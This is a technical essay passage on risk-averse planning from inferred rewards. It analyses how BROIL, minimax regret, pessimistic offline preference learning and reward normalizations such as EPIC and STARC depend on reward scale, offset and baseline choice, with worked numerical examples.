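Regret is measured from the best attainable return, which fixes its zero, but it still depends on scale. Brown and Niekum fixed the L1 norm of the weights because rescaling them can move the regret anywhere between zero and infinity. In the two-reward example, the VaR of regret at alpha = 0.95 is 6 for the safe action and 3c for the risky one, so the more cautious choice by this measure changes at c = 2. Fixing the norm excludes only the reward that is zero everywhere. Infinitely many of the remaining rewards can share an optimal policy but give different regrets, so the posterior still has to weigh them against each other.

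### Is the dependence a defect?

The case for calling this dependence on scale a defect has three premises:

1. Rewards that differ only in scale prescribe the same conduct.
2. Demonstrations and preferences do not distinguish between them.
3. A plan should not turn on an arbitrary choice among such rewards.

If all three hold, a planner whose choice changes with c is relying on a quantity that is neither a fact about the user nor learned from the data.

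In BROIL, Brown and colleagues rescale every sampled weight vector "because scaling a reward function does not affect the optimal policy". This is true for each reward on its own, but the agent has to act under two hypotheses at once. Whether it should take the risky action depends on whether a gain of 6 under R1 outweighs a loss of 3c under R2, which cannot be determined from the ranking of policies under each reward.

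Utility theory has the same gap. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013) describes von Neumann and Morgenstern's method, which measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome by the risks she would take to obtain it. This determines the ratios of the differences between one person's utilities, but not the size of her scale relative to another person's, or to the scale she would have if a different hypothesis about her were true. The paper therefore requires two utility functions to have the same zero point and scale before they are compared, and assumes that the functions in its database already do.

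If dependence on scale is a defect, risk-neutral planning has it too. Ramachandran and Amir's proof that the mean reward gives the best policy assumes that shortfalls under different rewards can be averaged. That average already requires some comparison of the rewards' scales, so it would be odd to object to the comparison only when the agent computes CVaR.

The data do limit the scale, however, if beta is known and the demonstrator has faced the same choice as the agent. Suppose that beta = 1 and that the demonstrator took the risky action once. The likelihood under the scaled R2 is 1/(1 + exp(3c)), which falls faster than the loss of 3c grows. Their product, which measures how much R2 counts against the risky action in the mean, never exceeds 0.28, compared with 5.99 for R1. A reward function with a very large scale therefore has little effect on the mean if one demonstration contradicts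 it, but a worst-case planner would still take it into account if it were among the samples.

The restraint disappears when the demonstrations agree with both hypotheses and the agent faces a new choice, because the likelihood then never falls as c grows. This is also the situation for which people want risk-averse planning, since an agent has little to be cautious about when a demonstrator has already shown it what to do.

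### Hypotheses that share a unit

The main objection to calling the scale of a reward function arbitrary is that it can reflect how much is at stake. Suppose the agent is unsure whether a machine failure would injure one worker or ten. The two reward functions differ in scale because ten injuries are worse than one, and normalizing them to the same size would discard the most important difference between them.

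In BROIL's machine-replacement experiment, a factory can replace a machine's parts, which is expensive, or let the machine age, which may damage it at an uncertain cost. The model has four states of ageing, two actions in each (replace the parts or do nothing), a discount factor of 0.95 and a uniform distribution over starting states. The experiment uses no demonstrations. The cost of replacement has a normal prior, and the cost of doing nothing has a gamma prior with a low expected value but an upper tail that gets longer as the machine ages. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 cost functions and optimized the soft-robust objective at alpha = 0.99, so the tail held the 20 worst samples.

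At lambda = 1, the agent never replaces any parts, because doing nothing has a higher expected return. As lambda falls, it starts to replace parts some of the time. At lambda = 0, it replaces them with some probability in the second and third states, and always in the fourth, where the machine is oldest. Brown and colleagues report that giving up a little expected return greatly improves CVaR.

This caution comes from the scale of the sampled costs. All returns here are negative, so the tail is mostly cost functions that happen to penalize neglect heavily. The experiment's description includes no rescaling of these samples, whereas the weights learned from demonstrations in the same paper all have a unit L2 norm.

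A simpler version with a single decision shows how much rescaling could matter. Suppose replacing the parts costs 10, while doing nothing costs 2 with probability 0.95 and 100 with probability 0.05. Doing nothing costs 6.9 on average, so a risk-neutral agent does nothing. At alpha = 0.95, the CVaR of the cost of doing nothing is 100, so an agent with the soft-robust objective replaces the parts whenever lambda is below 0.97.

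Scaling each pair of costs to unit L2 norm turns (10, 2) into (0.98, 0.20) and (10, 100) into (0.10, 1.00). The worst 5% for replacement now comes from the first pair, at 0.98, and the worst 5% for doing nothing comes from the second, at just under 1.00. The two options look about equally bad in the tail, and the agent replaces the parts only if lambda is below 0.02. If doing nothing could cost 1,000 instead of 100, the second pair would barely change, to (0.01, 1.00), because rescaling removes nearly all the information about how bad a breakdown would be.

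The two treatments in BROIL are consistent given where each scale came from. Brown and colleagues suggest that a prior like the one over costs might come from historical data. A factory's records of past breakdowns would be in money, so a cost function ten times as large would mean ten times as much money. The weights in their gridworld, however, come from one demonstration and a sampler, and nothing outside the model determines what a weight of 1 is worth. The objection is therefore a reason to keep a scale that someone has measured or estimated in a common unit, but not one that is large only because the prior allowed large values.

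Some evidence about behaviour does come with a unit. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked people how much they would pay to improve one language model's answer to another. They prove that no algorithm can always pick the model the developer would prefer if its only data are which answer won each comparison. In their example, one model avoids a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while the other has better spelling and style on two prompts and so wins two comparisons out of three. If the medical fix is worth 100 and each stylistic one 0.2, the first model is much better.

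Money has the property the researchers need, that a difference of $5 is worth five times a difference of $1, only if the value of a dollar stays the same over the range in question. They assume that it does. The payments were also hypothetical. The researchers then divide each person's answers by that person's standard deviation, which gives the five annotators' answers the same spread but removes any information about whether one annotator cares more than another. They therefore treat part of the scale as a nuisance even though the annotators answer in dollars.

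To measure candidate rewards inferred from behaviour in a shared unit, we would need two outcomes whose difference in value is known to be the same under every candidate. Paying and not paying a $1,000 repair bill might be such a pair. Without one, saying that the larger reward function has higher stakes means only that its numbers are larger.

### What mistakes reveal about stakes

A second objection is that the demonstrator's mistakes do reveal the scale of the rewards. People choose more reliably when the options differ more in value, so a low error rate suggests a large difference.

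A demonstrator's behaviour determines only the product of the rationality parameter beta and the scale of the reward. The usual objection to inferring the scale from the demonstrator's mistakes is therefore that it requires beta, which researchers assume instead of measuring. Inferring relative scales requires less, because if beta is the same under every candidate reward, the mistakes determine the relative scales whatever its value. But saying that beta is equal under R1 and R2 already presupposes a common unit of reward. In effect, the assumption defines that unit. With beta = 1, a unit is the gap in reward at which the demonstrator picks the worse of two options 27% of the time.

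One can adopt that definition, but it measures how easily a person can tell two options apart, not how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two corrections that nearly everyone would choose, one of an obvious spelling error and one of dangerously wrong medical advice. Both win close to 100% of the time, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat them as equally important. In principle the exact frequencies could separate them, since at beta = 1 a 99% win rate corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6 and a 99.99% win rate to a gap of 9.2. But measuring that difference would take thousands of repetitions of the same comparison, and preference datasets usually contain only one.

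They also tested the model on more than 25,000 judgements of willingness to pay. Rewards trained on these judgements predicted held-out ones with 56% less squared error than rewards trained on the choices alone. This is evidence that choices leave out information about intensity, though part of the gap may arise because rewards learned from choices are not in dollars. They also count it against Bradley-Terry that the stated amounts have a more peaked distribution with thinner tails than the logistic distribution. This evidence is weaker, because the logistic distribution in that model describes errors in a single comparison, not how the sizes of many improvements are spread.

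The shape of the errors is unknown as well as beta. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that noisy choices reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about the noise, and that nobody can check these assumptions against the choices, because utility is unobserved. Suppose option y is better than x by 1, and the noise shifts the difference by 2 in favour of x three quarters of the time and by 6 in favour of y the rest of the time. The noise averages to zero, yet the person picks x in 75% of cases. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the person prefers x, so a wrong assumption about the noise can change the direction of the inferred preference as well as its size.

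They propose also using response times, because people decide faster when the difference is larger. In this example the person picks x when the perceived difference is 1 and y when it is 7, so the choices of y are faster. If the person chooses x with probability p, they infer a preference for x only if, at every time t, the share of y choices already made is at most p/(1 − p) times the share of x choices already made. With p = 0.75 that factor is 3. Just after the y choices, the share is 1 for y and 0 for x, so the condition fails and they correctly do not infer that x is better.

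Under symmetric noise, response times also show which of two utility gaps is larger, but they do not determine the scale. The method assumes only that response time falls as the gap grows. If every utility were doubled, the curve relating response time to the gap could be stretched by the same factor and would predict the same times. Recovering the scale would therefore require knowing the curve, much as recovering it from error rates requires knowing beta.

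Planners in this literature mostly fix the scale by assumption. In BROIL, Brown and colleagues set beta to 10 and the norm of the weights w to 1. With both fixed, the demonstrator's error rate can affect which direction of w is plausible but not how large w is. They report very similar results for other values of beta, but also say that a large beta makes the robust policy match all of the demonstrator's actions, which it does not do when beta is 10.

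*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in a gridworld with a discount factor of 0.8 and beta assumed known at 1. The agent can reach the goal by a short cut across a tile whose reward is unknown, or by a detour around it, and the demonstration is consistent with either route being the best. Under the mean reward, the short cut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations lowers the short cut's value to 2.7, so the agent takes the detour. The short cut's lead of 2.8 is about 1.1 standard deviations, so a

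penalty of two is well above what is needed to change the route. But as with the unseen cell discussed earlier, a larger assumed beta would have made the inferred gaps between the known tiles smaller without much change in the spread at the unknown one, and a smaller penalty could then have changed the route.

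## Measuring return against a baseline or the best policy

An unknown offset is easier to remove than an unknown scale. In an endless task, an offset changes every policy's return under a given reward by the same amount, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's return from another's. Suppose a policy has return v under a reward R and a reference policy has return v_0. Replacing R with the equivalent reward cR + b changes the difference between them from v − v_0 to c(v − v_0), which still depends on the scale c. Potential shaping also cancels, because it subtracts E[Phi(s_0)] from both returns, but only if the two policies start from the same distribution of states. If the reference return comes from a demonstration that began somewhere else, part of the shaping stays in the difference.

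In BROIL, Brown and colleagues offer the difference between a policy's return and the baseline's as an alternative to plain return. They call it baseline regret, although higher values are better. With a linear reward it equals w · (mu − mu_0), so the baseline's feature counts, mu_0, need to be subtracted only once. The baseline's return under each sample doesn't depend on the policy being chosen, so, as Brown and colleagues note, it can be dropped from the mean term of the objective. A baseline therefore makes no difference to a risk-neutral agent, but it affects the CVaR term by changing which samples are in the tail.

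Javed and colleagues also derive a policy gradient for baseline regret but use plain return after that. In TrashBot, a baseline with episodes of the same length would cancel the term 100 × w_white. Repeating the experiment with such a baseline would test the conjecture that part of PG-BROIL's gain depended on an offset.

### Different references, different policies

Subtracting the return of any reference policy removes the offset, but the agent's choice depends on which policy we use. In the two-reward example, an agent that takes the risky action with probability p gains 6p over the safe action under R1 and loses 3p under R2. At lambda = 0 and alpha = 0.5, its CVaR relative to the safe action is −3p, so the best p is 0. Relative to the risky action, the agent loses 6(1 − p) under R1 and gains 3(1 − p) under R2, so the best p is 1.

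More generally, suppose the baseline takes the risky action with probability q. The agent's gain is 6(p − q) under R1 and −3(p − q) under R2. One of these is negative unless p = q, so the agent copies the baseline for any q.

Regret to the optimum compares the agent's return with the best attainable return under each reward function, rather than with a fixed baseline. The best return is 10 under R1 and 3 under R2, and no single policy attains both. The agent's regret is 6(1 − p) under R1 and 3p under R2. Its maximum regret is lowest at p = 2/3, where both regrets equal 2.

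| Reference | Its return under R1 | Its return under R2 | Best p | Best p if R2 is four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4/9 |
| Safe action | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Even mixture of both actions | 7 | 1.5 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Best attainable return | 10 | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Risky action | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Choosing a reference amounts to choosing the offset b discussed earlier. For example, subtracting 10 under R1 and 3 under R2 has the same effect as adding 7 to the returns under R2, which also gave p = 2/3. The chosen policy therefore depends on the offset set by the reference instead of any offset in the sampled rewards.

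The last column shows the effect of scale. If R2 is multiplied by c, the regrets are 6(1 − p) and 3cp, which are equal at p = 2/(2 + c), so the agent becomes more cautious as c grows. The fixed baselines seem unaffected by scale only because the example has two actions and copying the baseline is the only way to avoid a loss.

Suppose instead that the agent can improve on the baseline with action A, which gains 1 under R1 and 2 under R2, or action B, which gains 2 under R1 and 1 under R2. An even mixture gains 1.5 under both rewards and has the best CVaR. If R2 doubles, B gains 2 under both rewards and the agent always takes B. If R2 halves, A gains 1 under both and the agent always takes A. Removing this dependence on scale as well requires dividing by some measure of each reward's size, as normalized regret does.

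### Minimax regret

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses a set of feasible rewards instead of a posterior, given for instance by upper and lower bounds on the reward for each action in each state. A policy's maximum regret is the most its return can fall short of the optimal return under any reward in the set. The paper chooses the minimax-regret policy, which has the smallest maximum regret. If that regret is delta, no other policy can do better by more than delta under any feasible reward. In the two-reward example, delta is 2.

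They contrast minimax regret with maximin, which chooses the policy with the best worst-case return and which they consider too conservative. Under maximin, a reward that gives every policy a low return can determine the choice, even if the policies' returns hardly differ. With minimax regret, a reward counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better under that reward.

Minimax regret takes more computation. The worst case involves both a reward and the best policy for that reward, and Regan and Boutilier find it with a mixed-integer program that has one yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. They add this worst case as a new constraint, solve for a better policy and repeat. Exact solutions were feasible only for small problems, although a relaxation without the integer requirement had an average error well under 10%. The task is simpler with a finite list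 of sampled rewards. One can solve one decision process per sample to find the best return under that sample, then subtract these constants in BROIL's linear program.

Their experiments also used regret to choose questions for the user. Each question asked whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state was at least a given number. One rule selected the rewards that mattered most to the current policy or to its strongest rival. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this rule reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total width of the bounds on the rewards was still 67.8% of its original value, so most of the uncertainty did not affect which policy was best. Another rule, which always selected the reward with the widest bounds, reduced the total width to 15.6% but lowered regret more slowly.

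Minimax regret also produced policies with much lower regret under the true reward than maximin did. Part of this advantage may come from better questions, because the rule that focuses on the current policy selects different questions under the two criteria.

Comparing regret across rewards requires a common unit, which the questions put to the user can set. Regan and Boutilier point out that each question can be a standard gamble, in which the user compares a certain outcome with a lottery. If all the gambles use the same best and worst outcomes, those two outcomes fix the zero and the unit of every feasible reward.

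Regret to the optimum has another drawback, which fixed baselines do not share. An option that the agent never uses can change its choice. Suppose that a third action becomes available in the two-reward example, returning −20 under R1 and 9 under R2. The best attainable return under R2 rises to 9, and the regrets become:

| Action | Regret under R1 | Regret under R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0 | 9 |
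| Safe | 6 | 6 |
| New action | 30 | 0 |

No mixture has a worst regret below 6, so the agent now always takes the safe action, whereas before it took the risky one two thirds of the time. Using the criterion requires deciding which policies count as attainable, and in a large decision process, perhaps nobody has checked which of those are best under each reward.

### What justifies a baseline

A fixed baseline avoids this problem but needs its own justification, because an agent that maximizes the CVaR of baseline regret treats the baseline as free of risk. The choice of baseline can therefore change what the agent does, as in the earlier example of the unseen cell, whose unknown weight W has standard deviation s. If the baseline is the detour, which lowers the return by 2, the agent makes the same choices as with plain returns.

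Relative to crossing, the detour gains −2 − W. The CVaR of this gain is −2 − 2.06s, which is always negative, so the agent crosses however uncertain the cell is. Crossing becomes the cautious choice because the baseline crosses. Regret to the optimum also favours crossing if the agent has to pick one route outright, because the cell is as likely to be very good as very bad, and missing a large gain counts as much as suffering a large loss.

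The most direct justification for a baseline is a known safe default. If a machine can stop, or a clinic can continue its present treatment, and people have already accepted the results, it makes sense to ask how much worse a new policy might be. The argument does not require knowing the default's return under each candidate reward, because people have accepted its outcome. Doing nothing is a poor default when it has consequences of its own, as it does for a car in moving traffic.

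A default of this kind is among the three reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared in their work on inverse reward design:

- *The initial state.* They set the features of the initial state to zero, so that staying there has the same value under every sample. The agent then tends to stay where it is when the other rewards are very uncertain.
- *The training feature counts.* They subtracted the average features that the designer's reward function would produce in the training environment. The agent then tends to look for a trajectory like those in training.
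- *The log normalizer.* For each sampled w, they subtracted the logarithm of the sum (or integral) of exp(w · phi) over all trajectories, where phi is the feature vector of a trajectory. The result is the log probability of the trajectory for an agent that chooses noisily according to w.

The training feature counts were the best reference in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the test maps resembled the training maps, so a trajectory similar to those in training was usually available. They expect the right reference to depend on the situation. The choice of reference mattered less than whether the worst sample was taken separately at each time step or once for the whole trajectory. Taking it at each step was more robust, probably because no single sample then has to contain the worst case for every type of terrain.

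Subtracting the log normalizer from the return is close to measuring regret against the optimum when returns differ widely, because the best trajectory then dominates the sum. If we treat the two actions of the running example as the only trajectories, the log normalizer is 10.00 under R1 and 3.05 under R2, which gives p = 0.66. If we divide all four returns by ten, p falls to 0.54. As the returns shrink further, p approaches 1/2, its value when the baseline is an even mixture of the two actions. Subtracting the log normalizer removes the offset, but it makes the CVaR choice depend on the unit that all the rewards share, which does not affect the choice with the other references.

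Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that their agent avoids unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold, as well as ones that might be bad, such as lava. A reference drawn from familiar situations makes the agent prefer what is familiar.

### The demonstrator as baseline

When the data are demonstrations, the demonstrator's own return is an obvious baseline. The user offered this behaviour as an example, so doing about as well should be acceptable. Brown and colleagues compared this baseline with plain return in a small gridworld of red and white cells. The penalty for each colour is unknown, and entering the bottom-right cell ends the task. Moves in the four directions always succeed, and the discount factor gamma is 0.95.

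The agent sees one demonstration, which crosses white cells to the exit. It suggests that white cells are better than red ones and that exiting is good, but it includes no actions from the top-right states, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 samples by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with beta = 10 and weights of unit L2 norm, and computed CVaR at alpha = 0.95. They also tested two earlier methods, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning and linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL).

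| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| BROIL with plain return, lambda = 0 | Takes a shortcut through the red cell at the far right |
| BROIL with baseline regret, lambda = 0 | Avoids red completely |
| BROIL with baseline regret, higher lambda | Becomes more willing to take a shortcut |
| Mean reward (lambda = 1) | Takes a shortcut through red cells |
| LPAL | Avoids red, but moves partly at random and may take long to leave |
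| Maximum entropy | Moves partly at random, sometimes through red and sometimes away from the exit |

At lambda = 0, both versions of BROIL use the same posterior and the same degree of risk aversion, so the difference between them comes only from the reference. A simplified calculation, which ignores discounting and considers only the worst case, shows how. Suppose a shortcut crosses two white cells and one red cell, while the way round and the demonstration each cross five white cells. A white cell has reward −x and a red cell has reward −y, where y ≥ x and x² + y² = 1.

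The shortcut has a return of −(2x + y) and the way round has a return of −5x. Both returns are lowest when x = y = 0.71, where the shortcut gets −2.1 and the way round gets −3.5, so an agent that looks at plain return takes the shortcut. The way round has the same return as the demonstration, while the shortcut's return is lower by y − 3x. This difference is largest when x = 0 and y = 1, where the shortcut is worse by 1, so an agent that looks at baseline regret goes round.

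The plain-return policy therefore depends on the samples that penalize white heavily, and the baseline-regret policy on those that penalize only red heavily. Brown and colleagues similarly explain that their plain-return policy has to guard against samples that penalize white heavily and red only slightly more, while measuring against a demonstrator who stayed on white makes entering red riskier. In the simplified version, minimizing the worst regret relative to the optimal policy would give a third policy, which takes the shortcut 59% of the time.

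Because this task has a terminal state, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change which route is best. Every cell before the exit is red or white, so raising the penalty for both colours by the same amount gives the agent more reason to leave quickly. In the simplified version, an extra penalty of 0.1 per cell adds 0.3 to the shortcut and 0.5 to the way round. Subtracting the demonstration's penalty does not cancel this effect, because the routes differ in length. The difference between the two policies therefore does not show that an offset distorted the plain-return policy and that the baseline corrected it.

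The plain-return policy thus responds to a possibility that matters to the user: every step may carry a large penalty, which would make the long way round a serious mistake. Under x = y = 0.71, the return from going round is 1.4 lower than from taking the shortcut. The baseline-regret policy accepts that loss because the demonstrator incurred it too. But the demonstrator started from a different part of the grid, so the demonstration is weak evidence that anyone would choose a long white route from the top right.

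Brown and colleagues evaluated the methods under the posterior, without assuming a true reward. Both versions of BROIL did considerably better than LPAL and maximum entropy. The plain-return policy's return varied less across samples, while the baseline-regret policy followed the demonstration's return more closely and did better in the tail of baseline regret. Each version was therefore better at what it optimized, but this does not show that a user would want either one.

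LPAL also measures its policy against the demonstrator, but it optimizes for the worst case over all weight vectors up to a given norm, including those that contradict the demonstration. In the form that Brown and colleagues used, where the weights can have either sign, the worst case is minus the largest difference in feature counts. The best the agent can do is therefore to match the demonstrator's feature counts exactly. The same copying occurred in the two-reward example, and matching the counts here required random detours.

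### References in learning from preferences

Separate work on offline learning from preferences, where the agent has only a fixed set of comparisons, arrived at the same subtraction from statistical theory. Instead of a posterior, it uses a confidence set, which contains the true reward with high probability. It then picks the policy with the best worst case over that set, an approach known as pessimism.

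Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a linear reward with weights theta and fit it by maximum likelihood. They then score each policy by its estimated reward minus a penalty:

theta_hat · (mu − v) − f × √((mu − v)ᵀ (Sigma + kI)⁻¹ (mu − v))

Here mu is the policy's average feature vector, v is a reference vector, f is the radius of the confidence set and k is a small positive number that keeps the matrix invertible. Sigma is computed from the feature differences between the two options in each comparison. The penalty is large if mu − v points in a direction where the compared options hardly differed.

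They explain the need for v with two actions whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The compared options differ only in the second feature, so the comparisons contain no information about the weight on the first, which adds the same amount to both actions. With k = 0.01 and no reference, the penalties are 10.05f and 10f. The unknown common part makes up most of both penalties, which differ by only 0.05f. With v = (1, 0) as the reference, the penalties are about f and 0.

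Subtracting a constant vector can change the policy that maximizes Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic score. Their remark that the policy stays the same is true of an agent that simply maximizes the estimated reward. Suppose that the estimated weight on the second feature is 0.5 and f = 1. Without a reference, the action (1, 1) leads by 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45, so the pessimistic agent takes it. With the reference v = (1, 0), that action scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the other scores 0, so the agent takes the other. Without the reference, the uncertainty common to both actions makes the agent almost risk-neutral, as a large random offset does with CVaR.

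Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to rewards that need not be linear and may depend on a whole trajectory. Their confidence set contains every reward function that explains the comparisons nearly as well as the best-fitting one. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes the smallest difference, across this set, between the policy's return and the average return of a reference distribution of trajectories. They subtract the reference return because comparisons limit the uncertainty about the difference between two trajectories' rewards, but not about the reward of a single trajectory. They add that an earlier method for ordinary rewards subtracts a similar term to obtain a robustness guarantee instead.

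A short derivation shows what the reference makes possible. Let G(policy, r) be the policy's return minus the reference's return under r, let r* be the true reward, and suppose that r* is in the confidence set. The chosen policy's gain under r* is at least its smallest gain over the set, which is at least the smallest gain of any rival, because the agent picked the policy for which this number is highest. Hence

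G(rival, r*) − G(chosen, r*) ≤ max over r in the set of { G(rival, r*) − G(rival, r) }

The left side is how far the chosen policy falls short of the rival in true return. The right side depends only on how well the data determine the difference between the rival and the reference. Without a reference, the right side would contain the rival's return under two different rewards, whose unknown offsets could make it arbitrarily large. If the rival is the reference itself, the right side is zero, so the chosen policy is at least as good as the reference.

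For n comparisons and d features, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − delta, the shortfall from the best policy is at most √((d + log(1/delta))/n) times a coverage factor, up to constants. This factor has the same form as the penalty above, applied to the difference between the best policy's features and v. The bound holds for any v, but a poor choice can make it useless. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the most common feature vector in the data. For the reference, Zhan and colleagues recommend the distribution that produced one of the two trajectories in each comparison. They prove that the agent can compete with any target policy that the data cover, where coverage depends on both the target and the reference.

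These suggestions amount to using the data-collecting policy as the baseline. Unlike a safe default or a demonstrator, this policy doesn't have to be considered good. It is used because the comparisons relate other policies to it most precisely. However, the agent may keep a mediocre policy for lack of evidence. For example, if the confidence set consists of R1 and R2 and the data came from someone who chose between the two actions by tossing a coin, the agent will also choose at random.

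Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, also subtract the reward of a reference policy, for the same reason as Zhan and colleagues. They study comparisons whose labels have been randomly flipped to protect privacy or altered by an adversary. Their bound is proportional to the radius of the confidence set, which has to be larger when labels are noisier. It also grows with the square root of a ratio that compares the feature differences between the target policy's answers and the reference's with those between pairs of answers from the model that generated the data. The ratio is large if the target differs from the reference in ways that the paired answers rarely differ from each other.

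*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to the reward model itself in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method trains an ordinary reward model, fine-tunes it to be pessimistic, and then optimizes a policy against it. Its coverage condition is again relative to a reference policy. If the data cover a high-quality policy well and the reward model can represent the true reward, the learned policy is also of high quality.

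*OPRIDE* (2026), which chooses new questions for the user, uses pessimism differently. For a given reward function, it uses a low estimate of each policy's value to allow for errors in the value function. It keeps the policies that could still be optimal and asks about the pair whose values vary most across the plausible reward functions.

The reference in these methods cancels only the offset. The scale comes from the assumed model of the judge. Zhu and colleagues mention that the preference model could include a temperature parameter, which they set to 1. This fixes the unit of every reward in the confidence set, just as setting beta by hand does.

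## Normalizations of scale and offset, and which ones restore invariance

Subtracting a reference return removes the offset of each sampled reward but leaves its scale. Dividing by a second difference in return removes the scale too. Suppose that three policies have returns v, v_1 and v_2 under some reward function. If we multiply the reward by c and add an offset k to every return, the ratio (v − v_1)/(v_2 − v_1) becomes

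((cv + k) − (cv_1 + k)) / ((cv_2 + k) − (cv_1 + k)) = (v − v_1)/(v_2 − v_1)

so neither c nor k affects it. Normalized regret is a ratio of this kind, in which v_1 and v_2 are the best and worst attainable returns. Most of the methods described so far normalize the reward weights instead, before they compute any returns, and part of the dependence can survive.

### A test for normalizations

A risk-averse plan is invariant if the agent chooses the same policy when we replace each sampled reward with an equivalent one, using a different scale, offset and potential shaping for each sample. One way to achieve this is to normalize every reward in an equivalence class to the same representative, so that the planner gets the same input whichever one was sampled. The other is to use a planning criterion that depends only on quantities these rewards share, such as which of two policies has the higher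 return.

Both follow from a condition in the catalogue of ambiguities by Skalse and colleagues. An application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if it gives the same output for any two rewards that the data cannot distinguish. Because the application here takes a list of sampled rewards rather than the single reward in their setting, the condition has to hold for each sample separately.

Measuring the distance between two reward functions raises the same problem, because equivalent rewards should be at distance zero. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposes a distance called EPIC. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) proposes a family of distances that are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike. Both methods put each reward into a canonical form and then divide by its size. A planner could do the same to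 each sampled reward.

The table shows the test results for these and other candidates. The results assume an endless task, in which a constant reward per step is an offset.

| Normalization | Scale | Offset | Shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights w at unit L1 or L2 norm | Removed | Remains if the features can express a constant | Remains if the features can express it |
| Rewards bounded, for instance between −1 and 1 | Remains | Remains | Remains |
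| Reward for staying in one state fixed at zero | Remains | Removed | Removed only if the agent starts in that state |
| Rewards centred, then divided by their norm | Removed | Removed | Remains |
| Canonical rewards divided by their norm (EPIC, STARC) | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Returns mapped so that the worst is 0 and the best is 1 | Removed | Removed | Removed |
| Returns centred, then divided by their standard deviation | Removed | Removed | Removed |
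| Normalized regret | Removed | Removed | Removed |

### Unit norms and fixed points

A unit norm is enough when the equivalent rewards that the features can express differ only in scale, as in the Reacher experiment. But in many problems each state belongs to exactly one type and each type has its own feature, so adding b to every entry of w adds b to every reward.

Suppose two states have rewards (1, 0), a gap of 1. Adding 1 to both gives (2, 1), and rescaling to unit L2 norm gives (0.89, 0.45), so the gap is 0.45. If we add 10 instead, the gap after rescaling is 0.07. If we subtract 0.5, it is 1.41, the largest possible. Rescaling to unit norm therefore makes the scale depend on the unknown offset, and it doesn't fully remove the offset.

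The same thing happens in the two-reward example if each action has its own feature, so that each reward's weights are its two returns. Rescaling to unit length turns R1 into (0.93, 0.37) and R2 into (0, 1). At lambda = 0 and alpha = 0.5, the best p is then 0.40. Adding 20 to both returns under R2 before rescaling turns R2 into (0.66, 0.75) and raises the best p to 0.58.

Even where a unit norm passes the test, the relative scale of the samples depends on the units of the features. Suppose one candidate reward depends only on distance and another only on collisions. If a researcher records distance in centimetres instead of metres, the feature counts for distance become 100 times as large. Because the first candidate's weight is still normalized to 1, its returns also become 100 times as large, while the second candidate's stay the same.

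Bounds on the rewards limit how far a reward can be scaled or shifted, but they don't normalize it, because the sampler can still draw many members of each equivalence class.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points, one of which was to subtract a chosen state's reward from all rewards, so that this state's reward is zero. This removes a constant offset. It also removes shaping if the agent starts in the chosen state, s_0, and can stay there. Shaping changes the reward for staying by (gamma − 1) × Phi(s_0) per step, which adds up to a discounted total of −Phi(s_0) over an endless task. Shaping changes every other policy's return by the same amount, so the subtraction cancels it. If the chosen state is some other state s, the returns still include the difference Phi(s) − Phi(s_0).

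### Centring and canonical forms

In an endless task, subtracting the average reward and dividing by the norm removes the offset and the scale. It does not remove shaping, which changes rewards by different amounts in different states.

Suppose an agent moves left or right once and then stays where it is forever. Moving left has reward 1 and the other three possible transitions have reward 0. The centred rewards have an L2 norm of 0.87, and after dividing by this norm, the returns of the two policies differ by 1.15. Shaping that gives both final states a potential of 10, with gamma at 0.95, changes the four rewards to 10.5, 9.5, −0.5 and −0.5 but leaves the two returns at 1 and 0. The norm of the centred rewards rises to 10.5, so the returns differ by only 0.095 after division, a twelfth of the earlier difference. The range of returns before division is 1 with or without shaping, because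 shaping moves the best and the worst return equally.

In tasks that end, centring the rewards can also change which policy is best. In the gridworld that Brown and colleagues used, suppose a white cell has reward −0.45 and a red one −0.89. Subtracting the average of the two gives +0.22 for white and −0.22 for red. The best policy then changes from reaching the exit quickly to staying on white cells forever.

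EPIC handles shaping by adding three averages to each reward:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[gamma × R(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − gamma × R(S, A, S')]

Here S and S' are states and A is an action, drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. If shaping raises the potential of s', the reward R(s, a, s') rises, but the average reward for leaving s' falls by enough to cancel the increase. The potential of s cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

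The canonical form is itself a shaped version of R, and writing out its return shows what the shift is. Starting from s_0, every policy's return falls by

E[R(s_0, A, S')] + gamma × E[R(S, A, S')]/(1 − gamma)

This is the return of an imaginary agent that acts at random and jumps to a random state at every step. Putting rewards into EPIC's canonical form therefore amounts to measuring returns against a baseline policy that no agent could follow.

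The main canonical form in *STARC* uses a real policy as the baseline:

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + gamma × V(S')]

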